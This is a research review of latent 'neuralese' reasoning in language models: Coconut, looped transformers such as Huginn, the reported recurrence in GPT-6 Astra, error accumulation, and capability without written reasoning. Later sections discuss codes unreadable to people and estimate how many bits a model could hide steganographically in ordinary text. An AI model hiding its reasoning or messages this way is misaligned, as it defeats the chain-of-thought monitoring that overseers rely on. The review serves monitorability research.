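Vector length matters once the loop supplies the depth. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared small Coconut models of equal total size on a graph task. A model with two layers and 768-entry vectors got 96 percent right, while one with 12 layers and 320-entry vectors got 72 percent. This fits the proof by Zhu and colleagues, in which the vector must have room for every point the search might reach.

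Xu and Sato generalise the difference in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025). Written reasoning can work through a calculation one operation at a time, so the number of steps grows with the total number of operations. At each step, latent reasoning can do every operation whose inputs are ready, so the number of steps grows only with the longest chain of dependent operations. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 steps one at a time, or ten rounds if the model adds them in pairs. To do this, the latent model needs a network whose size grows with the whole calculation. A looped transformer also reprocesses the entire text on every repeat, so one repeat takes far more arithmetic than writing one token, although Xu and Sato argue that the waiting time is similar.

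Text has one proven advantage over vectors. A model draws its tokens at random, so it can run random trials in its written reasoning. Xu and Sato show that this lets it estimate the number of solutions to certain problems, which deterministic latent reasoning cannot do efficiently under a standard assumption. The "13 Arguments" post's claim that neuralese is strictly more powerful in the limit is therefore true only if the latent model also has a source of randomness. Adding noise to its vectors could provide one, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

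These results don't show that current models are too shallow for problems of practical size. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that an ordinary transformer with 80 layers could in principle decide connectivity in a graph of 2.1 billion points in one pass, given enough blank tokens. The theorems do support the view that vectors can save many steps on problems with a lot of parallel structure. When every operation in a calculation depends on the one before, the longest chain includes every operation, so most of the saving disappears.

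### The case for words

The "13 Arguments" post argues that text may lose little of value even though vectors can carry more, because tokens divide the space of possible vectors into the categories that matter. Once a model has worked out that a sum is 132, for example, it rarely needs to know how the late layers got there. The post adds that a narrow channel might even help, because the early layers can specialise when they don't have to deal with everything left over from the previous pass. Discrete tokens may also be easier to correct than vectors.

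The Soft Thinking results offer some support. When QwQ-32B spread its probability over several next tokens, they were mostly prepositions or punctuation marks, so choosing one lost little. But Soft Thinking passes on a mixture of token vectors, which leaves out most of the hidden state, and QwQ-32B had learned to reason in tokens. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what a model could do if it had learned to pass on whole vectors from the start.

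Words also combine, so four tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10²⁰ different sequences. Matching all 65,536 raw bits of a vector would take almost 4,000 tokens, but if only 1 percent of those bits are usable, about 40 tokens could match them. *Use more text than one token to avoid neuralese* proposes adding a small decoder that turns each output vector into a phrase or a paragraph, which the model then reads back in. A commenter doubts that the text would stay readable. If it only stored the vectors, the system would still be opaque by the rule of Sheffield and colleagues.

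Models could also write much more densely than they do. Commenters on the same post observe that written reasoning is full of stock phrases and repetition, and that its entropy is low compared with other text that models write. They argue that if bandwidth were a serious constraint, training would already have pushed models towards text like *Finnegans Wake*, with several languages and invented words packed into every line.

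The low entropy is weaker evidence of spare capacity than it looks. A model can be almost certain of its next token because it has already done the computation, and it could be just as certain if it wrote in a very dense shorthand. The repetition is better evidence, since a model short of space would presumably stop repeating itself. Even so, some repetition may be useful as filler, and training may not have produced denser codes yet. Most written reasoning probably has room to spare, but a model that used all of it might be no easier to read than one that used vectors.

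### Evidence from human thinking

Both sides also appeal to human thought. Albert Einstein wrote to the mathematician Jacques Hadamard that words "do not seem to play any role in my mechanism of thought". He described combining signs and images at will and looking for words only later. Some people report having no inner monologue. Such reports are hard to check, and people may be wrong about how they think.

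Clinical evidence is more useful. The "13 Arguments" post cites a 2015 study by Langland-Hassan and colleagues, which found no correlation between impaired inner speech and problems with attention or planning. The study included only 11 patients, though, and tested inner speech only by asking them to judge rhymes silently. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson made a stronger case in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), which reviews evidence that some people who have lost nearly all use of language can still do arithmetic and solve logic problems, and that the brain's language areas are largely inactive when healthy people do such tasks.

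People can reason without words, but they may still do worse without notes. Most people write things down when a problem gets long, even though the brain, unlike a standard transformer, can keep feeding its own activity back into itself. Hardly anyone multiplies two eight-digit numbers in their head, for example. This suggests that a stable written record is useful even to a reasoner that can take many steps in sequence internally.

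The comparison with human note-taking may be unfair to neuralese, because people forget interim results within seconds, while a computer can store a vector exactly. People also cannot record the state of their own brain and reload it later, so we cannot tell from their reliance on notes whether words would work better than a saved brain state.

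## What models that reason in vectors have gained and what they cost to train

Researchers have tried two main ways of letting a language model reuse its hidden states without turning them into text. Coconut feeds the last hidden state back in as the next input, and looped transformers repeat layers before producing each token. Coconut is closer to neuralese, but developers have built much larger looped models, probably because those are far easier to train.

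### Coconut

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut, a model built on GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. The model reads a question, and a special marker then switches it to latent mode. In this mode, the program feeds the final layer's hidden state back in as the next input instead of using it to choose a token. After six of these steps, a second marker switches the model back to text, and it writes the answer.

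Hao and colleagues taught GPT-2 to reason in vectors by starting with written solutions and replacing the steps with vectors one at a time. For a school mathematics problem with a three-step solution, the model first learns to write all three steps. Next, two vectors replace the first step, and the model learns to write the second and third steps after them. Four vectors then replace the first two steps, and so on until only the answer is left in text. Training gradually adjusts the vectors to make the remaining text easier to predict, without anyone specifying what they should contain.

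The researchers used three tests. GSM8k consists of school mathematics problems, and in ProntoQA the model has to apply chains of logical rules. In ProsQA, which they designed, the model gets a network of statements such as "every grimpus is a rorpus", with many dead ends, and has to find which conclusion follows. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| How GPT-2 worked | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
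|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote out its reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Answered directly | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Same training stages, blank "pause" tokens instead of vectors | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Same training stages, nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Vectors from the start, no stages | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |

On ProntoQA, Coconut was slightly more accurate than written reasoning and averaged 9 steps, including its six vectors, compared with 92.5 tokens. On ProsQA, it was almost 20 percentage points more accurate and averaged 14.2 steps, compared with 49.4.

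But the vectors contributed very little to that 20-point lead. GPT-2 did almost as well on ProsQA when the same training stages replaced the removed steps with blank tokens or with nothing. Gradually taking away the written steps seems to have produced nearly all the improvement. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that computing capacity may not have limited performance on the two logic tests.

Written reasoning was also a weak baseline on ProsQA, where it scored 77.5 percent, less than a point above answering directly. The model tended to commit to one path, and in one example it reached a dead end and made up a link so it could continue. Recent reasoning models often go back and try another route, so we can't infer much from this score about how they would do.

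The vectors helped on school mathematics, where Coconut scored 10 points more than the version with blank tokens. Accuracy also rose each time the researchers increased the number of vectors per step, from zero to one and then to two. Coconut still scored almost nine points below written reasoning, but it took a third as many steps.

### Looping a block of layers

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model called Huginn from scratch. It has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers, in three groups. To produce a token, it goes through these steps:

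1. Two opening layers turn the text so far into vectors, e.
2. The program sets a working state, s, to random numbers.
3. Four core layers take e and s and compute a new s. The model repeats this step, usually 32 times.
4. Two closing layers turn the final s into probabilities for the next token.

With 32 loops, the model runs through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers before each token. The core receives e again on every loop because otherwise the result would depend too heavily on the random starting state. Geiping and colleagues compare this to an optimisation procedure that needs the data at every step. They randomly varied the number of loops during training so that the model would work with more or fewer loops.

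To measure what the loops added, the researchers trained a matching model that ran through the core only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, that model got 2.2 percent of school mathematics problems right and the looped model got 10.2 percent. After 800 billion tokens, the looped model got 42.1 percent right with 32 loops and none right with one.

The twin had the same number of parameters and the same data, but the looped model ran through 16.5 times as many layers per token. Training Huginn took about as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. The comparison therefore shows that loops can turn extra computation into better answers without extra parameters, but not that they use computation better than a larger model would. OLMo 2, an ordinary model with seven billion parameters, got 66.2 percent on the same test, though it had trained on five times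 as many tokens.

The loops did not replace written reasoning either, because Huginn wrote out its working for these scores. Extra loops also stop helping beyond a certain number. On one test of everyday situations, the model did nearly as well with eight loops as with more. On a set of hard science questions, it stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops if the prompt contained no worked examples, but with 25 to 50 examples it kept improving up to about 32 loops. Loops seem to help most when the prompt contains a lot of material to work through.

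### Why vectors are expensive to train

When a model trains on existing text, every token is already known, so the hardware can process all positions in a passage at once, in a single pass. With Coconut, the input at each latent position after the first is the output of the previous one, so the model has to compute them in order. A solution with n vectors therefore takes n + 1 passes. Six vectors take seven passes, and replacing a modern chain of thought of 10,000 tokens with as many vectors would take 10,001.

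This is less of a disadvantage in reinforcement learning, where a model has to generate its attempts one token at a time anyway. But the developer can still compute the weight updates for all the tokens in finished attempts in parallel, which isn't possible for vectors that depend on one another.

Looped models largely avoid this problem, because all positions can go through the first loop together, then the second, and so on. The loops still have to run one after another, so each forward pass takes longer. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that the usual KV cache stores separate keys and values for every loop, so memory use also grows with the number of loops.

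Looping makes a model answer faster only if it shortens the written reasoning enough. An ordinary model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens runs through 60,000 layers in sequence. If it ran through all its layers four times per token, it would have to finish within 250 tokens to be as fast. Coconut doesn't have this problem, because each vector takes about as long to produce as a token and it uses far fewer steps.

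Training also takes a lot of memory, because working out how each weight affected the result normally requires storing the intermediate results of every loop. Geiping and colleagues used truncated backpropagation, which traces the effects back through only the last eight loops, so memory use no longer depends on the number of loops. Training then gets no direct signal about what the earlier loops did, although they use the same weights.

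Loops can also make training unstable. Huginn's first large training run failed because the hidden states at all positions became nearly identical, so the model could not distinguish one token from another. In the second run, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, and 32 loops were no better than one. The third run worked after the researchers changed how the layers rescale their vectors and lowered the learning rate. Most of these variants had worked about equally well in small models, so small-scale trials would not have revealed these problems. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) tries to stabilise the loops with a gate that tends to leave the state unchanged.

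A model learning to reason in vectors also has no library of good examples to imitate, whereas people have written down an enormous amount of reasoning in words. When Hao and colleagues skipped the gradual stages and trained Coconut on questions and answers alone, it did worse on all three tests than a model that answered directly. Another method, CODI, gets around the lack of examples by using a teacher that reasons in text. According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), CODI trains a model to give correct answers while also matching its hidden states to the teacher's at certain steps.

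Coconut and CODI both convert a model that has already learned from text, which avoids slow sequential passes over trillions of tokens of pre-training. But the converted model may keep working as it did before. In experiments by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, converted models hardly used their vectors. Learning from written solutions also does little to train a model to develop ideas that words can't express, which was supposed to be a main advantage of vectors. Looped models can train on ordinary text from the start, because each set of loops still ends in a token.

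### Results in 2026

Most research on converting models to reason in vectors has used small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* reproduced Coconut and CODI on models of up to four billion parameters, far smaller than leading models. Chen and colleagues used GPT-2, which did no better when reasoning in vectors than when reasoning in writing.

Looped models have grown larger, but the larger ones use fewer loops. Anthropic's Claude Fable wrote the overview of this research in the post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* The post's author had not read most of the papers, so the details are less certain than those for Huginn. According to the overview, no model at least as large as Huginn has used more loops than Huginn's average of 32. Ouro, from 2025, uses four. The largest looped model in the overview, Loopie, from July 2026, has 20 billion parameters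 and uses two.

The overview also describes a 2026 experiment in which ordinary looped models with 318 million parameters got worse somewhere between three and six loops and failed completely at nine. A more stable version could train with up to 12 loops.

The numbers may be so low because, for a fixed amount of computation, researchers have usually found it better to increase a model's parameters than its loops. Loopie's developers present their model as an exception. One commenter on the post reads the Loopie paper as showing that two loops make computation about 30 percent faster than separate layers would, because the hardware moves fewer weights in and out of memory. This speedup is useful but has little to do with vectors carrying more information than words.

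### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, predicted that the leading AI company would adopt neuralese in March 2027. Its model would pass vectors from one token to the next and keep a long-term memory of vectors. The forecasters thought companies had not done this yet because it wasted too much computing power in training and gained too little. They expected better techniques to increase the gain, and post-training, where vectors are less of a handicap, to become a larger share of training.

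As of early December 2026, three months before the predicted date, no company has announced a leading model that passes vectors from token to token, and published experiments give little evidence that one would outperform written reasoning. But the forecasters seem to have been right about the obstacle, because the technique that has reportedly reached a leading model, looping, preserves most of the parallel training.

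Companies could still find neuralese worthwhile once they spend enough on reinforcement learning. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests that the shift in spending toward reinforcement learning may explain why OpenAI turned to loops now, though researchers had been studying them since 2023.

### What is known about Astra

OpenAI has not published the design of GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, The Information reported, based on an anonymous source, that the model uses recurrent depth. According to Kahn, OpenAI used the method for only part of the model. Hashim explains that loops are commercially attractive because they can get better performance out of a smaller and cheaper model.

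Pachocki stated that the model's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's but, as Hashim notes, did not deny that it uses loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses from this statement that the model has three or four loops, but the statement limits only the total depth, and many combinations of layers and loops would fit.

Looping a model a few times does not make it neuralese by Roger's test. Even Huginn, with 32 loops, performs about 530 heavy operations per token. It would need more than 600 loops to reach the stricter limit of 10,000 operations, and more than 6,000 loops to reach Roger's limit of 100,000.

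Geoffrey Irving, quoted in the same post, thinks limits like these are far too generous. Experts in circuit complexity told him that a limit on depth has to be very low to restrict what a system can compute. His objection seems fair. Roger's test is good at separating models that write regularly from those that don't, but a model could do a lot of hidden reasoning and still pass.

The number of loops may also be easy to change. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that Pachocki's statement would be true of a model with a "dial" for the number of loops that is set low for now. To give an ordinary model more layers, a developer has to add and train them, but Huginn could run with 64 loops even though it had rarely used that many in training. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra could do the same.

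Two changes that save computation could turn a looped model into something much closer to neuralese. Geiping and colleagues tried both on Huginn without retraining it:

- **Keeping the working state.** Instead of starting each token from random numbers, the model starts from the final state of the previous token. This saved one or two loops per token.
- **Sharing the KV cache between loops.** To save memory, later loops overwrite the keys and values of earlier ones. When the model starts on the next token, its first loop reads results from the last few loops at earlier positions. Sharing did not lower Huginn's score on a conversation test.

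Both changes let late results return to the start of the computation without passing through a written token, which an ordinary transformer cannot do. With the first change and 32 loops, the longest hidden path grows by about 500 heavy operations per token, so it would pass Roger's limit after about 200 tokens, even though the model was writing readable text throughout. Huginn probably carried little reasoning forward this way, because Geiping and colleagues designed it to reach much the same result from any starting state, but a model trained with such a route might learn to use it.

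Pachocki's figure rules out both changes for Astra if it covers every hidden path through the whole text, but not if it covers only the layers and loops for a single token. He doesn't say which it covers, and that matters more than the exact number of loops.

### Mathematics without written working

The best public evidence of what Astra can do in its hidden states comes from tests that make it answer without writing out any reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one such test before the model's release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), gives the full results.

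According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models AISI had tested before, the highest figure was about six minutes. Both figures are estimates of how difficult the problems are for people, not of how long the models spent on them.

A separate estimate supports this. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a person would take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing without written reasoning. This time has doubled roughly every year since 2019, reaching about three minutes with GPT-5.5. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used 37 of the same benchmarks and estimated 15 to 40 minutes for Astra.

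That range is very rough, because Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the benchmarks, and the collection has too few long tasks to show where it would start to fail. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of two to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. Without these, the estimate was two and a half hours. When they left out the benchmarks with near-perfect scores, it was about nine minutes. All three estimates are above GPT-5.5's, but the interval for GPT-5.5 runs from less than a minute to about an hour.

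The loops could account for the size of this jump, but it isn't clear that they do. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a finding from open models that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can do without written reasoning. At that rate, doubling the layers would make that length about six times as great, close to the increase from six minutes to 40. But its author is not very confident in the 1.3 figure and expects repeated layers to help less than new ones.

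Some of the detailed results also look like effects of greater depth. In one benchmark, the model must follow a chain of references through a table, where each step depends on the one before. GPT-5.5 got 63 percent right, while Astra got everything right on chains of up to ten steps. On abstract visual puzzles, the score rose from 28 to 92 percent. But the sudoku score rose only from 25 to 31 percent, even though sudoku also seems to need many dependent steps.

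Adding meaningless filler tokens raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by as much as 12 points, from a base of 77 percent. In an ordinary transformer, filler tokens allow more parallel computation but add no depth, so the gain suggests that Astra's hidden abilities don't depend on depth alone. The gain is harder to interpret if Astra shares its KV cache between loops, because each filler token could then also add depth.

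Astra probably also differs from earlier models in its size, data and training, any of which could have improved its hidden reasoning. Models had been getting better at hidden reasoning for years before anyone reported a model with loops, and Raschka points out that making a model larger can reduce its need for written steps. OpenAI could isolate the effect of the loops by training two smaller models, one with loops and one without, on the same data and with the same amount of computation, then testing both on the same problems.

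## Finding and correcting errors in vectors and in words

Published latent reasoners usually take only a few steps, such as Coconut's six vectors. A written chain of thought can run to 10,000 tokens, and over that many steps even small errors in vectors could add up. One of the main arguments for tokens is that they prevent this.

### Rounding and relays

Amplifiers on old analogue telephone lines boosted the noise along with the voice, so long-distance calls got noisier with each amplifier they passed through. On a digital line, each relay detects whether the incoming pulse is a 0 or a 1 and sends out a clean copy, which removes any noise too small to make it misread the pulse.

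Choosing a token can remove small errors in a model's hidden state. Suppose the last hidden state after "47 + 85 =" is slightly off. As long as the model still chooses "132", the next pass starts from exactly the same token vector as it would have without the error. Some noise stays in the KV cache, but it can only move up through the layers, so it soon reaches another token choice. If the model passed on the hidden state itself, it would pass on the error too, and nothing in the 4,096 numbers would distinguish the error from the message.

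Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, turned this argument into theorems. One says that written reasoning is unaffected by errors too small to change the most probable token, which is true almost by definition. Another gives the error in a chain of M vectors if each step adds fresh random noise and multiplies existing errors by L:

expected squared error = squared noise of one step × (1 − L^(2M)) / (1 − L²)

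This is exact only if a step stretches every error equally, whereas real networks amplify some errors and shrink others. Three simple cases show how much can depend on the details:

| What each step does | Result after 1,000 steps | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarges one early error by 1% | The error is about 21,000 times as large (1.01^1000) | The growth rate never changes, and nothing corrects the error |
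| Adds fresh noise and leaves old errors alone | The total is typically about 32 times one step's noise (√1000) | The noise is equally large at each step and independent of earlier noise |
| Rounds to a symbol, misreading it only if the noise exceeds five standard deviations | About 0.06% of chains contain a misread symbol | The noise follows a bell curve, can go either way and is independent at each step |

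Small changes to these assumptions greatly change the results. If the errors in the second case all pushed in the same direction, they would add up to 1,000 times one step's noise. This matches a theorem in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026), in which the worst-case error grows in proportion to the number of steps when L is 1. If each step instead shrank old errors by 10 percent, the total would level off at about 2.3 times one step's noise, however long the chain. With rounding, if the threshold were three standard deviations instead of five, 93 percent of chains would contain a misread symbol.

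The size of error needed to change a language model's choice of token depends on how certain the model is. Zou and colleagues calculate that a token with a probability of 99 percent leads its nearest rival by at least 4.6 on the model's internal scoring scale, while one with 60 percent may lead by only 0.4. Models also usually draw tokens at random instead of taking the most probable one, so even when one token has a probability of 99 percent, a model would pick a different one about ten times in 1,000 draws. Many of these changes are harmless, such as "so" for "therefore", but rounding to a token can add errors as well as remove them.

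### Noise in trained models

To test the theory, Zou and colleagues added random noise to two versions of GPT-2, one that reasoned in text and one that used Coconut's six vectors. On school mathematics, the text version's accuracy stayed level up to a certain amount of noise and then dropped sharply, while Coconut's began to fall with even the smallest amounts. Noise hurt Coconut less on ProsQA, the logic test with many dead ends, perhaps because a slightly wrong vector can still lead to the right conclusion there.

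The test favoured text because the noise was added just before the model chose a token, where rounding could remove it. The test also doesn't measure how large a model's own errors are. Zou and colleagues think accumulated noise explains why Coconut does worse than written reasoning at mathematics, but noise has little time to accumulate in six steps, and Coconut's score rose when Hao and colleagues gave it more vectors.

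*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) measured how closely the vectors a model predicted while reasoning about images matched the correct ones. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, similarity was 0.48 for the first vector and 0.43 for the seventh. When the researchers supplied the first six correct vectors, similarity for the seventh rose to only 0.48. Errors accumulated, but most of the mismatch was already present in the first vector.

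### Networks that absorb noise

An ordinary forward pass is a long chain of vector steps. Huginn runs through 132 layers without rounding any intermediate result to a token, and it still works because training adjusts later layers to handle the output of earlier ones. The relay argument can therefore apply only to much longer chains, or to networks that have not learned to keep their errors small.

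Kavuncu and Hafez (2026) showed in *LSTM-UT* that networks can learn this. They trained small looped transformers to apply Rule 30 to a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, performing one update per loop. Rule 30 computes each new cell from the old cell and its two neighbours. It is chaotic, so one wrong cell soon spoils the rest of the row.

After training on up to 12 updates, the plain model became unreliable somewhere between 18 and 31, and it got no rows completely right at 60. With a single change, keeping only 90 percent of the old hidden state at each loop, the model got 99.6 percent of rows right at 60 updates. Across six designs with some form of decay, all 30 training runs reached 60 updates, and 29 still got more than half the rows right after 1,000. These designs halved a small error within six loops, while those without decay took at least 32.

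So a network can do its own rounding, but Rule 30 makes this easy because every cell is either 0 or 1. To absorb noise, a network has to treat slightly different vectors as the same, and it then loses the fine distinctions that were supposed to make vectors better than words. For example, if the network ignores a small difference as noise, it can't also use that difference to record that one plan looks slightly better than another.

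Decay did not improve recall either. When Kavuncu and Hafez trained models to recall an earlier row after up to 20 updates, the plain model and the one that kept 90 percent of its state both recalled 54 percent of rows exactly. The model that kept only half recalled 45 percent. A more complex design, with learned gates that control what it keeps, recalled 68 percent and was also reliable at 60 updates.

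Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, argue that language models reasoning in vectors are stable too, and call the process a "contractive descent" towards the answer. They trained a function to fall with each step of the reasoning, and it did so in 99 percent of chains. This evidence is weaker, because a function that only measured how far along the reasoning a vector was would also fall at each step, even if errors were growing.

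### Accuracy and the number of steps

If noise were the main problem, accuracy should fall as a model takes more latent steps. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*, stopped trained models after four, five or six steps on three tests of school arithmetic. The table shows some of the results as percentages of correct answers.

| Model and test | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
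|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with CODI, GSM8K | 36.6 | 41.2 | 42.1 |
| Llama 1B with CODI, GSM8K | 48.0 | 54.7 | 55.5 |
| GPT-2 with CODI, SVAMP | 41.5 | 41.0 | 41.0 |
| GPT-2 with Coconut, MultiArith | 41.7 | 70.0 | 71.7 |

More steps usually helped, but each added step helped less. Late steps corrected some wrong answers but also made some right ones wrong. When the researchers added a small program that estimated whether further steps would help, Coconut's score on MultiArith rose from 71.7 to 78.9 percent with 11 percent fewer steps. But these models were trained to use six steps, so the results provide little evidence about chains of hundreds.

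Looped models have also run for more loops than they trained with. In *UpLoop* (2026), the average score of a model trained with up to three loops rose slightly with four, from 58.1 to 58.6. In *dLoop* (2026), accuracy on school mathematics peaked at 79.2 percent with two extra loops and stayed near 78 with three to five, although the model had trained with at most three. Stability depends heavily on the design. In *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026), models with several stabilising features did about as well with five or six loops as with four, while a version that only fed the input back in got much worse.

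How well a looped model handles inputs longer than those in training depends partly on luck. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) found that some training runs on binary addition produced models that could add much longer numbers than those in training, while others produced models that failed soon after the training range. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) links such failures to drift in the stages of a model's computation.

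Extra loops can cause errors even without noise. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with three loops to determine which points in a graph are connected, using graphs made of four-point paths. With six loops, the model solved 16-point paths perfectly, but it failed with fewer or more. Each loop triples the distance over which the model can detect a connection, but also adds a slight bias towards treating all points as connected. After too many loops, the model reports connections that don't exist. The bias always acts in the same direction, so unlike independent noise, it doesn't partly cancel out.

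### Wrong tokens and occasional rounding

Rounding removes only errors too small to change the token. If a model writes "47 + 85 = 122", every later step can copy the 122 correctly and the total will be ten too low. If one step in 1,000 goes wrong like this, 63 percent of 1,000-step chains will contain at least one mistake.

The same thing happened in vectors when Kavuncu and Hafez disturbed the hidden state enough to flip some cells. Models with decay often went back to applying Rule 30 correctly, but to the wrong row. Either kind of stability keeps the code readable but does not ensure that its contents are true.

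A model may not need to round at every step. If errors grow by 1 percent a step, rounding every 50 steps keeps any error from growing by more than about 64 percent between roundings. A looped transformer already runs several steps before it rounds.

The timing of rounding also seems to matter. Chen, Zhou and colleagues interrupted a small Coconut model mid-search and made it commit to its most probable token before continuing. This markedly delayed its progress towards the answer, while noise of a similar size had little effect. An early choice may do more harm than noise while a search is still comparing options. It is better to round a finished result, such as "132".

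A model can also round to codes that aren't ordinary words. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) describes a model that reasons in a short series of discrete codes and determines when to stop. The model averaged 63.2 percent on the tests, and forcing it to stop after four codes lowered its score by 12.4 points. Such codes could give a model the benefits of rounding without making its reasoning readable to people.

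### Many attempts at one problem

A model that draws its tokens at random can attempt the same problem 16 times and get 16 different solutions. If each independent attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, at least one will be right 97 percent of the time. A program can then take the most common answer or have another model choose one.

Coconut and CODI compute each vector from what came before without any randomness, so repeating the reasoning gives the same result. This is also a problem for training with DeepSeek's method, which scores each attempt relative to its group. If 16 attempts were identical, they would all score average and the model would learn nothing from them.

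*Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) restored randomness by adding noise to the vectors or by randomly switching off parts of the network (dropout). One Coconut attempt solved 34.0 percent of school mathematics problems, and at least one of four random attempts was right on 46.7 percent. With written solutions, a single attempt solved 42.9 percent, and at least one of four was right on 50.7 percent. The four Coconut attempts took 24 steps in total, while one written solution took about 30.

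That result is promising only if something can pick out the right attempt. You et al. trained a model to score the vectors, and its choice among four attempts was right 34.5 percent of the time, barely better than a single attempt without randomness. They also used the scorer to guide a search, keeping the highest-scoring partial chains at each step. On two of the three tests, this worked about as well as scoring complete attempts, but it did worse on the hardest one.

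Random noise is also a crude way to produce new ideas. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *GTS*, made 32 attempts at each problem and measured how far the best one raised the log-odds of the correct answer. The average gain was 9.94 for sampled text and 1.09 for Coconut with mild dropout. Stronger dropout made even the best attempt worse on average. Adding a small network that learned what noise to use raised Coconut's gain to 1.84.

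The difference between text and vectors is probably smaller than these averages suggest. Once a written solution contains the answer, the model is nearly certain of it, which causes huge changes in log-odds. Text gave a substantial improvement on 62 percent of problems, mild dropout on 61 percent, and the learned noise on 82 percent.

### Rereading and editing

Written reasoning also lets a model find the mistakes that rounding leaves behind. After writing "47 + 85 = 122", it can return to that line, redo the sum and continue from 132. Each token is a definite choice that the model can question or replace without discarding everything before it. Pre-training data also includes many examples of people checking their work and admitting mistakes, but none of anyone correcting a vector.

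A model can attend to its earlier vectors too, but it has to learn how to use them. Kavuncu and Hafez tested a looped model that stored every earlier state. When trained on up to six updates, two of three versions looked up the stored copy of a row they had to recall. When trained on up to 12, none of the versions that learned the task relied on the stored copy.

Developers can also train a model on its own written solutions, keeping only the ones that reach the right answer. Vectors need more work to judge. To train their scorer, You and colleagues ran 128 random continuations from each vector and counted how many ended in the right answer.

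Some researchers have tried to make vectors easier to inspect and edit. Chang and colleagues found that a linear formula could turn a model's vectors into close matches for the hidden states behind the corresponding written steps. Small edits to an early vector changed up to 24 percent of answers, but they chose the direction of these edits using the correct answer, which a model checking its own work wouldn't have. Deleting all the vectors changed only 11 percent of answers, so most answers did not depend on them.

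A model may depend on its vectors even when they contain no reasoning about the problem. *CALR* (2026) tested a system called Render-of-Thought, whose accuracy fell from 43 percent to 1 percent when researchers removed its vectors. When they replaced the vectors with those from a different problem, it still got 42 percent right. Correcting a mistake in those vectors would probably not have changed the answer. A discrete system in the same study hardly needed its codes, since deleting them lowered its accuracy only from 53 to 51 percent. Anyone who plans to rely on reading or editing a model's hidden steps needs to check first that changing the contents changes the answer.

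## How much a message hidden in ordinary text can carry

A code hidden in ordinary text is made of tokens, so small errors disappear each time the model writes a token, as they do in plain notes. But the code can carry far less information than vectors, because the model can use only the choices that the visible text leaves open.

If a writer can use any of eight synonyms at some point in a sentence, the choice carries log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Twenty such choices in a paragraph carry 60 bits, enough to store six numbers below 1,000. The total is smaller if the paragraph has to keep natural word frequencies. If people use one of the eight words 65 percent of the time and each of the others 5 percent, a writer who matches those frequencies gets only about 1.9 bits from each choice. The paragraph then holds about 38 bits, enough for three such numbers.

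The paragraph's visible text carries much more information than its hidden message. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) gives an estimate for English that works out to about 3.7 bits per token, so 150 tokens carry about 555 bits, nine times the 60 bits that can be hidden in them. A single vector of 4,096 entries holds more than ten times those 60 bits, even if only 1 percent of its raw bits are usable.

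### The limit set by the visible text

To be perfectly hidden, a message must not change how often any given text appears. *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2025) derives from this that, on average, the number of hidden bits cannot exceed the entropy of the visible text. A token that the model would write anyway 99 times in 100 therefore has almost no room for a message.

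Modern chat models leave little room for hidden messages. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effective number of next tokens that Llama models choose between. Training a model to be a helpful assistant cut this number by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of an answer, it could fall from 12 to 1.2, or from 3.6 bits per token to 0.26. At the lower rate, a paragraph of 150 tokens could hide at most 39 bits, even if every choice of token were used to encode the message.

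Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, found a higher capacity than Yang and colleagues did. Answers of 1,274 characters by a small Llama 2 chat model could carry an average of 783 hidden bits, or roughly 370 bits for a paragraph of 150 tokens. Part of the difference arises because Yang and colleagues left out the least likely tokens at each step.

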